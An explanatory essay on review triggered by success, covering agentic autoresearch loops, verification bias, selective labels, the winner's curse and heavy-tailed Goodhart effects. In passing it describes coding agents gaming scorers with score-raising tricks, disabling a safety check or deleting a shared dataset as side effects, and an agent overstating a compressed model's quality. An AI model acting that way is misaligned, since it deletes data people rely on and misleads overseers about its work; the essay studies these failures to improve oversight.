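# What human reviewers miss when they see only outputs flagged as successful

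## How review triggered by success is set up

In success-triggered review, people inspect an automated system's output only after an automatic check has marked it as promising. This happens wherever machines produce more than anyone can read. A trading firm tests thousands of strategies on past prices, and its analysts study the few that would have made money. A software team lets a coding agent attempt many fixes and reads the ones that pass the tests. The check determines which outputs people read, and most go unread. People who rely on the system therefore learn about it mostly through its apparent successes. They may never hear of good work that the check rejected, or of damage that an attempt did before it failed. Reviewers do see bad work that passes the check, but it is already marked as promising when they read it.

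The arrangement has four parts. A generator produces candidate outputs. Today it is often an agent, meaning a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself. A run is one attempt by the generator, including every action it took to produce its output. A scorer, which may be a test suite, a metric or another model acting as judge, rates each candidate. A threshold determines which ratings count as a success, and outputs that clear it are flagged. A human reviewer reads the flagged outputs. The rest are unflagged, and are discarded or stored unread.

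For loops in which an agent rewrites the code that trains a model, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, put most of this into symbols. A proposer suggests a patch ρ to the current training pipeline P. An executor runs the patched pipeline and obtains a metric m. An acceptance rule then typically keeps the patch if

m(P + ρ) − m(P) > ε

where ε is a margin for noise and a higher m is better. No human reviewer appears in this description, and the loop runs perfectly well without one. People come in afterwards, to read what it kept.

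### Autoresearch

The best-known public example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a script of about 630 lines released in March 2026. It divides the work among three files. The human writes instructions in the first. The agent edits the second, which contains a small language model and its training procedure. The third holds the data preparation and the evaluation, which the agent must not change. The agent makes a change, trains the model for five minutes, and checks the validation loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text that it did not train on. If the loss has gone down, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it reverts the change and tries something else. It can do about twelve runs an hour, or a hundred in a night, and the human has a log to read in the morning.

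According to the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), a third-party walkthrough of the code, the log records only an identifier, the score, the memory used, a short description and a status of keep, discard or crash for each run. The full printout goes to a single file, which the next run overwrites. A kept change becomes the starting point for all later runs, hours before a person looks at it.

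VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that the agent ran 126 experiments in one overnight session and reduced the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. Karpathy then left an agent working on a small model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 improvements. These carried over to a larger model, where together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy also tested the improved recipe in five identical training runs, described in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a public record for the code base from which autoresearch derives. The runs averaged 0.2690 on a composite of 22 tests, where 0.2565 was enough to pass. This is a good check of the flagged changes as a bundle, on a bigger model and a different measure, but the entry describes no such check of the roughly 680 other changes.

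Results from the same leaderboard suggest how often a run can pass a threshold by luck. For an earlier record, Karpathy trained one unchanged recipe seven times. The scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and by chance alone four runs passed and three failed. Validation loss is less noisy than this composite score but still noisy, and autoresearch keeps a change after any improvement at all. The AI company Prime Intellect set a stricter rule for a similar contest, in which 18 models competed to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* explains that to claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from fixed random starting points and reach an average loss of 3.27859, slightly below the nominal target of 3.28. The extra margin reduced the chance of passing by luck alone to roughly one in a thousand. However, the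 rule requires eight training runs per claim, and a small but real gain may not meet the threshold.

### Four outcomes, and side effects

An output can be good or bad whatever its score, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The output is good | The output is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged: a person reads it** | True success | False success |
| **Unflagged: nobody reads it** | Missed success | Correct discard |

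"Good" here means good for the person's intended purpose, which the score only approximates. A false success may be wrong, useless, or the product of a trick that only raises the score. A missed success is a good output that the scorer did not flag.

After the two-day run Karpathy knew the totals of the two rows, about 20 and about 680. Dividing the top row into its two cells takes reading and retesting. Dividing the bottom row would mean opening the very runs that the arrangement exists to leave closed. It is easy to forget that this has not happened. The investor Garry Tan, in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, reproduces a chart of a session with 83 experiments and 15 kept changes, and comments that "every gray dot was correctly discarded." The chart cannot support that. A gray dot is a run that scored no better than the best so far, and whether the idea behind it was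 any good is a separate matter. (Statistics has names for the two distortions at work here: verification bias, when a test's result decides which cases anyone checks, and the winner's curse, when the top scorer owes part of its score to luck.)

Prime Intellect's contest offers some direct evidence that missed successes occur. Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after a single trial, or treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful normalisation technique because of its own bugs. The stronger models revisited ideas they had rejected. Claude Opus 5 set a new record by retuning one optimiser setting after the rest of the recipe had changed, and Claude Fable 5 found pairs of changes that helped together although each hurt on its own. A discard therefore shows only how one change performed in one recipe on one occasion. It is harder to say how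 often good ideas are lost this way, since these are selected examples from a contest whose results varied a good deal from run to run.

A side effect is a consequence of a run that the scorer does not measure, and it can occur in any of the four cells. If an agent deletes a shared dataset to free disk space, the dataset is gone whether the agent's patch then scores well, scores badly or crashes. Autoresearch logs memory use alongside the score but has no column for other consequences. Karpathy's instructions also tell the user to "disable all permissions" before starting the agent. This presumably refers to the prompts that would otherwise ask a person to approve each command, and an unattended loop could hardly work with them on. Prime Intellect's records contain a mild case, in which a model noticed that its code had changed unexpectedly and suspected that a helper agent had edited the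 shared working directory. Little harm resulted, but it could be much greater with live credentials or an open internet connection, and if the run then failed, nobody would have a reason to review it.

### Why people adopt it

The main reason is arithmetic. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper about institutions that receive more AI-assisted submissions than they can examine, states the constraint as

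V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time it takes to review one properly, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers either skip some outputs or review all of them less well. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

If a researcher needs 15 minutes to review each change, including both the edit and what the agent did, reviewing all 700 changes from the two-day run takes 175 hours. In an 8-hour working day, the researcher can cover less than 5% of them. Reviewing only the 20 flagged changes takes 5 hours, which fits within the day. Success-triggered review therefore satisfies the inequality by reducing V, since only flagged outputs count as needing review.

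The reduction in workload may not last. Ten such agents would produce 7,000 runs, of which 200 would be flagged at the same rate, and reviewing those would take 50 hours. A researcher with only 8 hours can skim, or can raise the threshold until only about 32 runs clear it. The threshold then depends on the researcher's available time instead of the quality of the outputs. Skimming has a drawback too. Naito points to research on patent offices, where examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

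Hiring has a limited effect because the number of reviewers tends to grow linearly, while output can compound. If the reviewing load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the staff covers ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years, of growth. Growth on that scale is plausible. Naito cites an analysis of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models raised their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on field and background. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times November's figure, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

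Naito's argument excludes fields where a mechanical check can establish that an output is correct. Autoresearch would be one of them if the only goal were to lower the loss on one set of text after five minutes of training, since a computer measures that loss and nobody disputes the number. Nobody would then need to read the kept changes. Karpathy, however, wanted a recipe that works on larger models, and a lower loss is evidence of that but doesn't prove it.

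### Review triggered by suspicion

Fraud detection and content moderation use the same four parts, but a flag means that something is probably bad. A bank's scorer rates card payments by how suspicious they look, and investigators open the top of the list. A platform's classifier passes likely violations to moderators. The public is the generator in both systems. Reviewers don't read the unflagged items here either, so a payment that looks ordinary gets no more attention than an experiment that scored badly.

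Mistakes among the unreviewed items come to light differently, though. When suspicion triggers review, cardholders call the bank about strange charges and users report posts that the classifier let through, so operators have a second, if crude, source of information about what they did not read. When success triggers review, no one makes similar reports about experiments that were wrongly discarded.

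The scorer also faces opposite pressures in fraud detection and in review triggered by success. Fraudsters try to stay below the threshold, so the cleverest fraud goes unread. An agent rewarded for high scores is under pressure to get above the threshold by whatever means work, so its cleverest bad outputs reach the reviewer looking like the best results. Unlike a fraud investigator, who looks for harm, someone reviewing a list of improvements is looking for improvements and will notice a side effect only by accident. An organisation can use both triggers, and many probably should, but runs that look neither promising nor alarming will still go unread.

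### When the arrangement is reasonable

Success-triggered review can still be reasonable, because reviewers often can't read every run, and a small random sample would include few of the improvements. It makes good sense when attempts take little time and compute, discarded attempts do no harm, and the scorer is reliable.

Autoresearch loses little when it throws away a good idea, because each trial takes only five minutes on one graphics processor and a later run may find the idea again. Karpathy's account of where the method applies rests on much the same point. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that it covers any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", directly or through a more efficient stand-in.

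Whether discards are harmless depends on where the runs take place. An edit to a text file can be reverted without hurting anyone, and Prime Intellect went further by confining its agents to a sandbox that could reach only the model's own interface. VentureBeat describes a plan by Eric Siu, the founder of an advertising agency, to apply the loop to marketing. An agent would vary landing pages, advertisements and cold emails, measure the rate of positive replies, and keep or discard each variant. Siu expects marketing teams that work this way to run more than 36,500 experiments a year, where most now run about 30. By the time the agent discards an email, real people have already received it. If the email was misleading or offensive, reverting it comes too late, and the score would show only a low reply rate.

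Reliability is the hardest of the conditions to judge. It depends partly on engineering. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), the evaluator measures every score outside the files that the agents can edit, so an agent cannot just print a better number or report a false running time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of Karpathy's loop to a "scalar and unambiguous" signal, which is whether the loss fell. But an unambiguous number can still be the wrong thing to optimise. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that people who scaled up the loop already regard this as its central weakness, and He and colleagues found a growing gap between gains inside such loops and gains on independent tests.

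*3 posts tagged “autoresearch”* (Willison, 2026) describes two projects that show how much the results depend on the scorer. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, the company's twenty-year-old template engine. After around 120 experiments, Liquid ran 53% faster on its benchmarks. Liquid also had 974 unit tests, so a change that gained speed by breaking the engine had a good chance of failing one of them, and Willison doubts the work would have been possible without them. Dan Woods used the same pattern, with 90 experiments, to make a very large language model run on a laptop. The agent compressed most of the model's weights to 2 bits each, reached more than 5.5 tokens (word fragments) per second, and reported that the quality was indistinguishable from that of a 4-bit version. Willison found the description of the quality tests "quite thin". Woods later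 discovered that the 2-bit version broke tool calling, the model's ability to operate other software, and moved to 4 bits at 4.36 tokens per second.

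## Theory: what the flagged outputs can and cannot reveal

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are good. A fairly accurate scorer flags 90% of the good outputs and 3% of the bad ones. The four outcomes then have these sizes.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 180 | 294 | 474 |
| **Unflagged** | 20 | 9,506 | 9,526 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A reviewer who opens the 474 flagged outputs will find that 294 (62%) are false successes. The main cause is the low base rate (the share of all outputs that are good), rather than a broken scorer. There are 49 bad outputs for every good one, so the 3% of bad outputs that the scorer flags outnumber the 90% of good outputs that it flags.

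Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

P(good | flagged) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the base rate of good outputs, s is the share of good outputs that the scorer flags (its catch rate), and f is the share of bad outputs that it flags. With π = 0.02, s = 0.9 and f = 0.03, the share of flagged outputs that are good is 0.018 / 0.0474, or 38%. The rule is easier to use with odds. Before scoring, the odds that an output is good are 1 to 49. A flag multiplies them by s/f, which is 30, so they become 30 to 49.

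The same scorer gives very different results at other base rates. If 10% of outputs were good, only 23% of the flagged ones would be false successes, but if 0.2% were good, the share would be 94%. An automated research loop probably drifts towards the second case as it uses up the easy improvements, so its flagged results become less trustworthy even if the scorer stays the same. Lowering f would reduce the share of false successes more than catching more of the good outputs would. At the original base rate, a scorer that caught every good output would still leave 60% of the flagged outputs false, while cutting f from 3% to 1% would bring that share down to 35%.

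If the reviewer catches 80% of the 294 false successes and wrongly rejects nothing, about 59 false successes get through along with the 180 good outputs. About a quarter of the accepted outputs are then bad, even after an automatic check and a human one. To get that share below 5%, the reviewer would have to catch about 97% of the false successes.

Even the 80% may be too high. The scorer has already passed every false success that reaches a reviewer, and a reviewer who looks at much the same evidence, such as passing tests or a higher score, will tend to pass them too. These rates are invented for the example, but experimenters have measured false promotions in real research loops.

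### Verification bias

A careful reviewer of the flagged outputs can reliably learn only that 38% of them are good. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes the equivalent point that a medical test's predictive values stay unbiased as long as the test result alone decides which patients doctors verify.

A reviewer cannot calculate the catch rate from the flagged outputs alone. It equals 180 / (180 + m), where m is the number of good outputs among the unflagged, and the flagged outputs contain no information about m. If m is 0, the scorer catches every good output. If all 9,526 unflagged outputs are good, it catches less than 2%. The reviewer's findings fit every value in this range equally well, and reading more flagged outputs would not narrow it. In practice, people rule out the lowest catch rates because they believe that good outputs are rare. That belief may well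 be right, but it comes from outside the review.

Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test. Everyone in the study takes the test, but doctors order a biopsy mainly for patients who test positive, so no one learns whether most of the patients who test negative have the disease. Begg and Greenes described the resulting bias and a way to correct it in 1983.

Checking a few unflagged outputs is the obvious remedy, but pooling them with the flagged ones distorts the results. Suppose the team also reads a random 1% of the unflagged outputs, about 95 of them. On average, it will find 0.2 good outputs and 95.06 bad ones.

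| | Good | Bad | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged, all read** | 180 | 294 | 1 |
| **Unflagged, 1% read** | 0.2 | 95.06 | 100 |

If an analyst counts the rows without weighting them, the scorer appears to catch 180 of 180.2 good outputs, or 99.9%, and to reject 95.06 of 389.06 bad ones, or 24%. The true figures are 90% and 97%. The pool contains every flagged output but only a hundredth of the rejected ones, so the unweighted count greatly understates both missed successes and correct rejections.

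Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. The analyst counts each item as 1/p items, where p is the probability that someone would read it. Flagged outputs keep a weight of 1, and the sampled unflagged ones get a weight of 100. The 0.2 becomes 20 and the 95.06 becomes 9,506, which restores the original table and its 90% and 97%. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* applies the same arithmetic to patients. Doctors had verified 109 of the 111 people with a given pair of test results, so a count of 8 becomes 8 × 111/109, or about 8.15.

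The 95 outputs will include 0.2 good ones on average. About 82% of the time they will include none, and the weighted estimate of the catch rate will be 100%. About 17% of the time they will include exactly one, which stands for 100 missed successes, and the estimate will fall to 64%. The estimated rejection rate is 97% either way. The estimated number of missed successes is right on average, but a single audit of this size provides almost no information about the catch rate. The sample has to be larger when missed successes are rarer.

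The correction can be large. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) reanalysed a study of diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the tissue. The study tested 900 women, but only 88 had a biopsy to verify the result. Among those 88, the test seemed to detect 79% of cancers. After inverse-probability weighting, the figure fell to 29%, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared rose from 80% to 97%. The corrected detection rate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 18% to 55%, because so few of the women with negative results had a biopsy.

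All of this assumes that, among items with the same test result, those that people verify resemble those that they don't. Random sampling guarantees this resemblance, but ordinary practice often breaks it. The data in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) contain an example. The test examined cells drawn from breast tumours with a needle. Of the tumours that tested negative, pathologists examined tissue from 139 and found 24 malignant, about 17%. The Begg and Greenes method applies that share to the 632 negatives without a tissue examination and infers another 109 cancers, which lowers the estimated share of cancers that the test catches from 97% to 86%. But 472 of those 632 had follow-up imaging, which found one cancer. Imaging is less accurate than pathology, but it is unlikely to have missed dozens. Doctors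 probably sent negative tumours to the pathologist when something else about them was worrying, so the tumours examined were more likely to be malignant than the rest.

A team that opened unflagged runs whenever one looked interesting would have the same problem. Its findings would cover only the interesting runs, and weighting them by 100 would not make them representative of all unflagged runs.

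### Selective labels

A doctor could order the missing biopsy, but in other settings the decision not to proceed prevents the outcome from being observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where we can observe whether a defendant returns for a court date only if the judge releases that defendant. In machine learning, the true outcome is called a label, and these labels are selective because earlier human decisions determine which cases have one.

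Unflagged runs fall between the two. Someone can retest a discarded idea if the files survive. But if the loop has reverted the edit and overwritten the printout, as autoresearch does, only the one-line log entry and whatever the version history retains are left.

Selective labels are a particular problem when a team wants to replace its scorer. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a company that wanted a model to take over small lending decisions from loan officers. The model's decisions were easy to test where it was stricter than the officers, because the borrowers had already repaid or defaulted. But if the model would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment outcome to check.

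In the running example, suppose the team runs a new scorer over the stored outputs. It flags 175 of the 180 outputs that reviewers know to be good, 200 of the 294 they know to be bad, and 100 that nobody has read. The new scorer has flagged between 175 and 275 good outputs and between 200 and 300 bad ones, so it might be far better than the old scorer or slightly worse. D'Amour discusses a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which the width of this uncertainty is proportional to the share of cases that the old system rejected and the new one would accept. The team could settle the comparison by reading those 100 outputs, but the lender would have to make new loans.

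Lakkaraju and colleagues compare a model with human judges using only past decisions. Their technique, contraction, relies on some judges releasing more people than others. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge and lets the model detain more of them, riskiest first, until its release rate equals that of a stricter judge. Every defendant the model releases has a known outcome, because the lenient judge released them too, so the model's failure rate can be compared with the stricter judge's, provided the judges see similar cases. A team can do something similar with a scorer by lowering its threshold for a week and reading the extra outputs. This shows what the usual threshold discards just below the cutoff, but nothing about outputs that score below the lowered threshold.

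Weighting alone cannot correct for the missing unflagged outputs, because it requires every output to have some chance of being read. Under strict success-triggered review, an unflagged output has no chance, so its weight would be 1/0. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) argue more generally that the standard corrections for selection bias often fail under selective labels, even when the records contain everything that influenced the decision.

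When records leave something out, a model can learn relationships that exist only among the cases people chose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes how this happens with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Some heart disease does not appear on an ECG. A patient with a normal ECG will usually have an invasive test only if something else, such as symptoms, alarms the doctor.

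Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of patients with normal ECGs have such invisible disease, and that doctors test 90% of those patients and 5% of the others with normal ECGs. Then 49% of the tested patients with normal ECGs would have the disease, compared with 0.6% of the untested ones. A model trained on the tested patients would therefore learn to associate a normal ECG with disease.

Schubert and colleagues trained three models on patients who had undergone the invasive test and measured how often each ranked a patient with the outcome above one without it, where chance is 0.5. The models scored between 0.74 and 0.77 among tested patients, but between 0.38 and 0.48, worse than chance, among untested patients. The two sets of scores are not quite comparable, because the untested patients had no diagnosis and the researchers had to use serious cardiac events within 30 days as a substitute.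 But models trained only on forms of the disease that show on an ECG still scored about 0.7, so the substitute outcome is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

A team that feeds reviewers' verdicts back into its scorer runs a related risk. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a model refitted only on the cases it accepted can end up arbitrarily far from the stable solution it should reach. In its example, the deployed model accepts only one type of case, and every accepted case turns out well, so the data contain nothing that could correct the model's mistake. A scorer that wrongly rejects a family of ideas could likewise keep rejecting them while its record among flagged outputs looked steadily better.

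### Side effects

Suppose 0.5% of runs have a harmful side effect, and the harm is equally likely at every score. Then 50 of the 10,000 runs are harmful. Reviewers open 4.74% of all runs, so they open about 2 of the harmful ones and miss the other 48. With a more selective scorer, reviewers would open fewer runs and miss more of the harmful ones.

The picture changes if harm and score are related. Let q be the share of runs that reviewers open, and let r be the harm rate among flagged runs divided by the harm rate among unflagged runs. The share of harmful runs that falls inside review is

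qr / (qr + 1 − q)

An r above 1 is plausible when the shortcut that raises the score also does the damage, as when an agent disables a safety check that slows its program down, while an r below 1 is plausible when harmful runs tend to fail. For example, an agent might delete a dataset and then crash because it needs the data. The table keeps the total at 50 harmful runs and also shows the total a reviewer would infer by assuming that unflagged runs resemble flagged ones.

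| Harm rate in flagged runs, compared with unflagged | Harmful runs inside review | Harmful runs outside review | Total inferred from flagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 17 | 33 | about 350 |
| The same | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| A tenth as high | 0.25 | 49.75 | about 5 |

Even if flagged runs are ten times as likely to be harmful as unflagged runs, two thirds of the harmful runs are unflagged and go unreviewed. Reviewers would open half of the harmful runs only if that ratio exceeded 20. If harm is more common in failed runs, reviewers would see no harmful runs in about three out of four batches of 10,000, and they might reasonably conclude that the system was safe.

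The last column poses the harder problem, because reviewers cannot determine r from flagged runs alone. A reviewer who has found 2 harmful runs cannot tell whether the batch contains 50 or several hundred. These counts are also upper limits on what review catches, since someone who reads only the final output of a harmful run may not see what the agent did to produce it.

### The winner's curse

Scores contain luck, and choosing the highest score selects for it. Suppose that 100 outputs are all equally good and that their scores differ only through normally distributed noise. Measure the scores in standard deviations from the common true value. The probability that all 100 fall below x is Φ(x)^100, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the probability density of the highest score, and averaging over that density gives

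E[max] = ∫ x · 100 φ(x) Φ(x)^99 dx ≈ 2.51

where φ is the normal density. The winner therefore looks two and a half standard deviations better than it is, although there was nothing to choose between the candidates. With 3 candidates the figure is 0.85, with 10 it is 1.54, with 1,000 it is 3.24 and with 10,000 it is 3.85. Most of the inflation arrives early, and a search does not have to be enormous to suffer from it.

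Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the problem is general and arises even when every individual estimate is unbiased, that is, right on average. The winning score is at least as high as the score of the truly best candidate, because otherwise that candidate would have won. The truly best candidate's score equals its true value on average, and that value is at least as high as the winner's true value. On average, then, the winning score is at least as high as the winner's true value, and it is strictly higher whenever noise can change which candidate wins.

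Real differences between candidates reduce the effect, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. They had simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. In a 2007 correction, they explained that an error in the simulation had understated the expected disappointment. When the gaps equal one standard deviation of the noise, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations instead of 0.22, even though the best option is selected 73% of the time. With gaps of two standard deviations, it is 0.21 instead of 0.05. A selection process can therefore pick the best candidate most of the time and still overstate its value.

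The usual correction pulls each score towards the average. If true values are normally distributed with mean μ and variance τ², and independent normal noise adds variance σ², then the expected true value behind a score y is

E[true value | y] = μ + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (y − μ)

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. Suppose 100 changes to a model have true effects on accuracy that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 2 points. Scores then have a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24 points, and the highest-scoring change will show a gain of about 5.6 points. The fraction is 1/5, so the expected true gain is 1.1 points. The change is probably still worth keeping, but most of its measured gain is luck.

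Measuring fewer changes more times each can improve the choice as well as the estimate. With the same 100 measurements, the team could test 25 changes four times each. Averaging would halve the noise and raise the expected fraction of the winner's measured gain that is real to 1/2. The winner's expected true gain would rise from 1.1 to 1.4 points, even though the team would test only a quarter as many changes. Testing ten changes ten times each would lower it to 1.3 points.

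*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that shrinkage can also change the winner when some scores are noisier than others. In the example above, a change that scores 6 points with a noise of 2 has an expected true gain of 1.2. A change that scores only 3 points, but with a noise of 0.5, has an expected true gain of 2.4, so it is the better choice.

A team needs τ² and σ² to apply the formula, and the scores of unflagged runs help estimate them even if nobody reads the outputs. Rerunning one unchanged recipe, as Karpathy did seven times, gives an estimate of the noise variance, σ². Subtracting σ² from the variance of all scores leaves τ², the variance of the true effects. A team that kept only the winning scores could not do this, because those scores come from one end of the distribution and have the wrong mean and spread.

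Hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates the prior from the whole group in this way. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did a similar paper a year later. Industry now uses more elaborate versions. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested one at Meta and found that it gave less bias and more reliable error ranges than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. Trading researchers make comparable corrections to the Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy's return with its risk.

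The team can also correct the winner's score without a formula, by measuring the winner again on held-out data or with new random starting points. The noise in the new measurement played no part in the selection, so on average the measurement equals the true value. In the example, it would be around 1.1 points. This works only if the team measures the winner once. If it measures the top twenty again and picks the best, the winning score will again tend to be too high.

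### When stricter selection stops helping

If the scorer's errors are normally distributed, a higher score always means a better output on average, though the gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score. A busy team could then safely raise its threshold and read only the highest-scoring outputs. That conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the error distribution.

In another hypothetical batch of 10,000 outputs, quality varies continuously. True quality and ordinary scoring error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Ten outputs of average quality also trigger a bug in the scorer that adds 20 points to their scores. The average true quality of the selected outputs depends on how many the team selects.

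| Outputs selected | Of which triggered the bug | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Top 474 | 10 | 1.45 |
| Top 100 | 10 | 1.72 |
| Top 20 | 10 | 1.19 |
| Top 10 | 10 | 0 |

Stricter selection helps at first, but then the bug accounts for more and more of the list, until the ten best-scoring outputs are no better than ten drawn at random. A reviewer who reads only those ten sees only the bug, while one who reads 474 would consider it a minor nuisance.

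In *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) proved a general version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people select hard on the measure. Thomas and Kwa write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and ask what happens to the average V among outputs with U ≥ t as the threshold t rises without limit. The answer depends on how quickly extreme values of V and X become rare (the tails of their distributions).

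Roughly speaking, a distribution is heavy-tailed if its extremes become rare more slowly than an exponential curve falls. If X is heavy-tailed in this sense, and V has sufficiently lighter tails, then

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V]

In the limit, the selected outputs are no better on average than the full set of generated outputs. If instead the tails of X are lighter than exponential, as with normal noise, and V has no upper bound, the average V of the selected outputs rises without limit.

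This happens because the likeliest way to reach a very high total depends on the tails of the two distributions. With normal distributions, each further unit of either component is much harder to get than the one before, so a very high total usually combines a moderately large V with a moderately large X. With heavy tails, each further unit gets relatively easier, and the total usually comes from one enormous component and one ordinary one. If X has the heavier tail, the enormous component is almost always the error. For example, true quality that follows a standard normal distribution exceeds 5 about three times in ten million, while errors that follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of occasional large shocks, exceed 5 about eight times in a thousand. An output that scores far above 5 is then nearly certain to owe its score mostly to error.

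Over the range of scores the team sees, the bug in the table has the same effect as a heavy tail, though it isn't strictly one because it adds a fixed amount. Exploitable scorers plausibly behave this way in practice, with mostly small errors and an occasional absurdly high score for an output that exploits a flaw.

The theorem assumes that selection filters outputs drawn from a fixed distribution, discarding those with low scores. It also assumes that V and X are independent, which is more doubtful. One critic in the discussion below the post objects that a human judge may assess ordinary proposals well but be completely unable to assess one that contains expert manipulation, and such errors do not behave like independent noise. Thomas and Kwa accept that independence is a strong assumption. They chose it to isolate the effect of selecting on noise and to show that selection can fail even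 when error and value are unrelated. Under independence, the selected outputs are never worse than average. But if the outputs with the largest errors also tend to be bad, strict selection can do worse than picking at random.

Light-tailed errors are not enough to make strict selection safe when the errors depend on true quality. The same discussion gives the example of a scorer whose errors are light-tailed and unbiased at every level of quality. It scores outputs perfectly if their true quality is more than one standard deviation from the mean, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. Above a very high threshold, mediocre outputs with lucky errors far outnumber outputs that are truly that good, so the average quality of the selected outputs levels off at about 1, however strict the threshold. If the scorer added the same noise to every output, the average would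 keep rising.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the result from filtering to training. It examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model learns to produce outputs that a second model, trained on human preferences, rates highly. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. If the errors in the ratings are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty yields ever more real value. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high ratings while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, so this failure is possible but not typical of such training. Thomas and Kwa also cite a proof by Cassidy Laidlaw that a different penalty, which punishes large departures more severely, limits the gap between the rating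 and the true value.

A safe threshold depends on the scorer's errors at the very top of the scale, where there are few examples to learn from. The scores alone cannot reveal these errors, because an extreme score could come from an exceptional output or a large scoring error. A team can find out by reading outputs at several levels above the threshold and checking whether quality keeps rising with the score. If quality levels off or falls, raising the threshold to save reading time will fill the reviewer's list with the scorer's worst mistakes.

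## Experiments on reviewers: rare errors and prior approval

The 10,000-output example assumed that the reviewer's catch rate was a constant 80%. In experiments the rate varies, and success-triggered review can lower it in two ways. A good scorer leaves few errors for the reviewer to find, and people are worse at finding things they rarely see. The reviewer also knows that everything in the queue has already passed a check, which affects how hard people look and what they conclude.

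### The prevalence effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for targets in crowded images somewhat like airport X-rays of luggage. The volunteers could look at each image for as long as they wanted. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets the prevalence effect.

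Fleck and Mitroff repeated the 2005 experiment two years later in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Twenty people searched groups of 3 to 18 photographed objects for a tool. Half worked under much the same rules as in 2005, and their results show what changes as targets become rare. The last two columns can be calculated from the hit and false alarm rates.

| Images with a tool | Tools found | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
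|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 81% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 69% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 |

Sensitivity measures how well a person can tell images with a target from images without one. The criterion measures how much evidence the person demands before reporting a target. With H for the hit rate, F for the false alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve,

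d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

These values are approximate because they come from group averages. Still, sensitivity hardly changes, while the criterion more than doubles. Participants could see the tools just as well when tools were rare, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one.

This adjustment is sensible if the goal is to make fewer errors in total. Suppose the participants had kept their first-row habits in 1,000 images of which 20 contained a tool. They would have missed 2 tools and raised about 7 false alarms, for a total of about 9 errors. With the stricter criterion, they missed 6 tools and raised fewer than 1 false alarm, for a total of about 7. But tripling the misses makes the overall result worse if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

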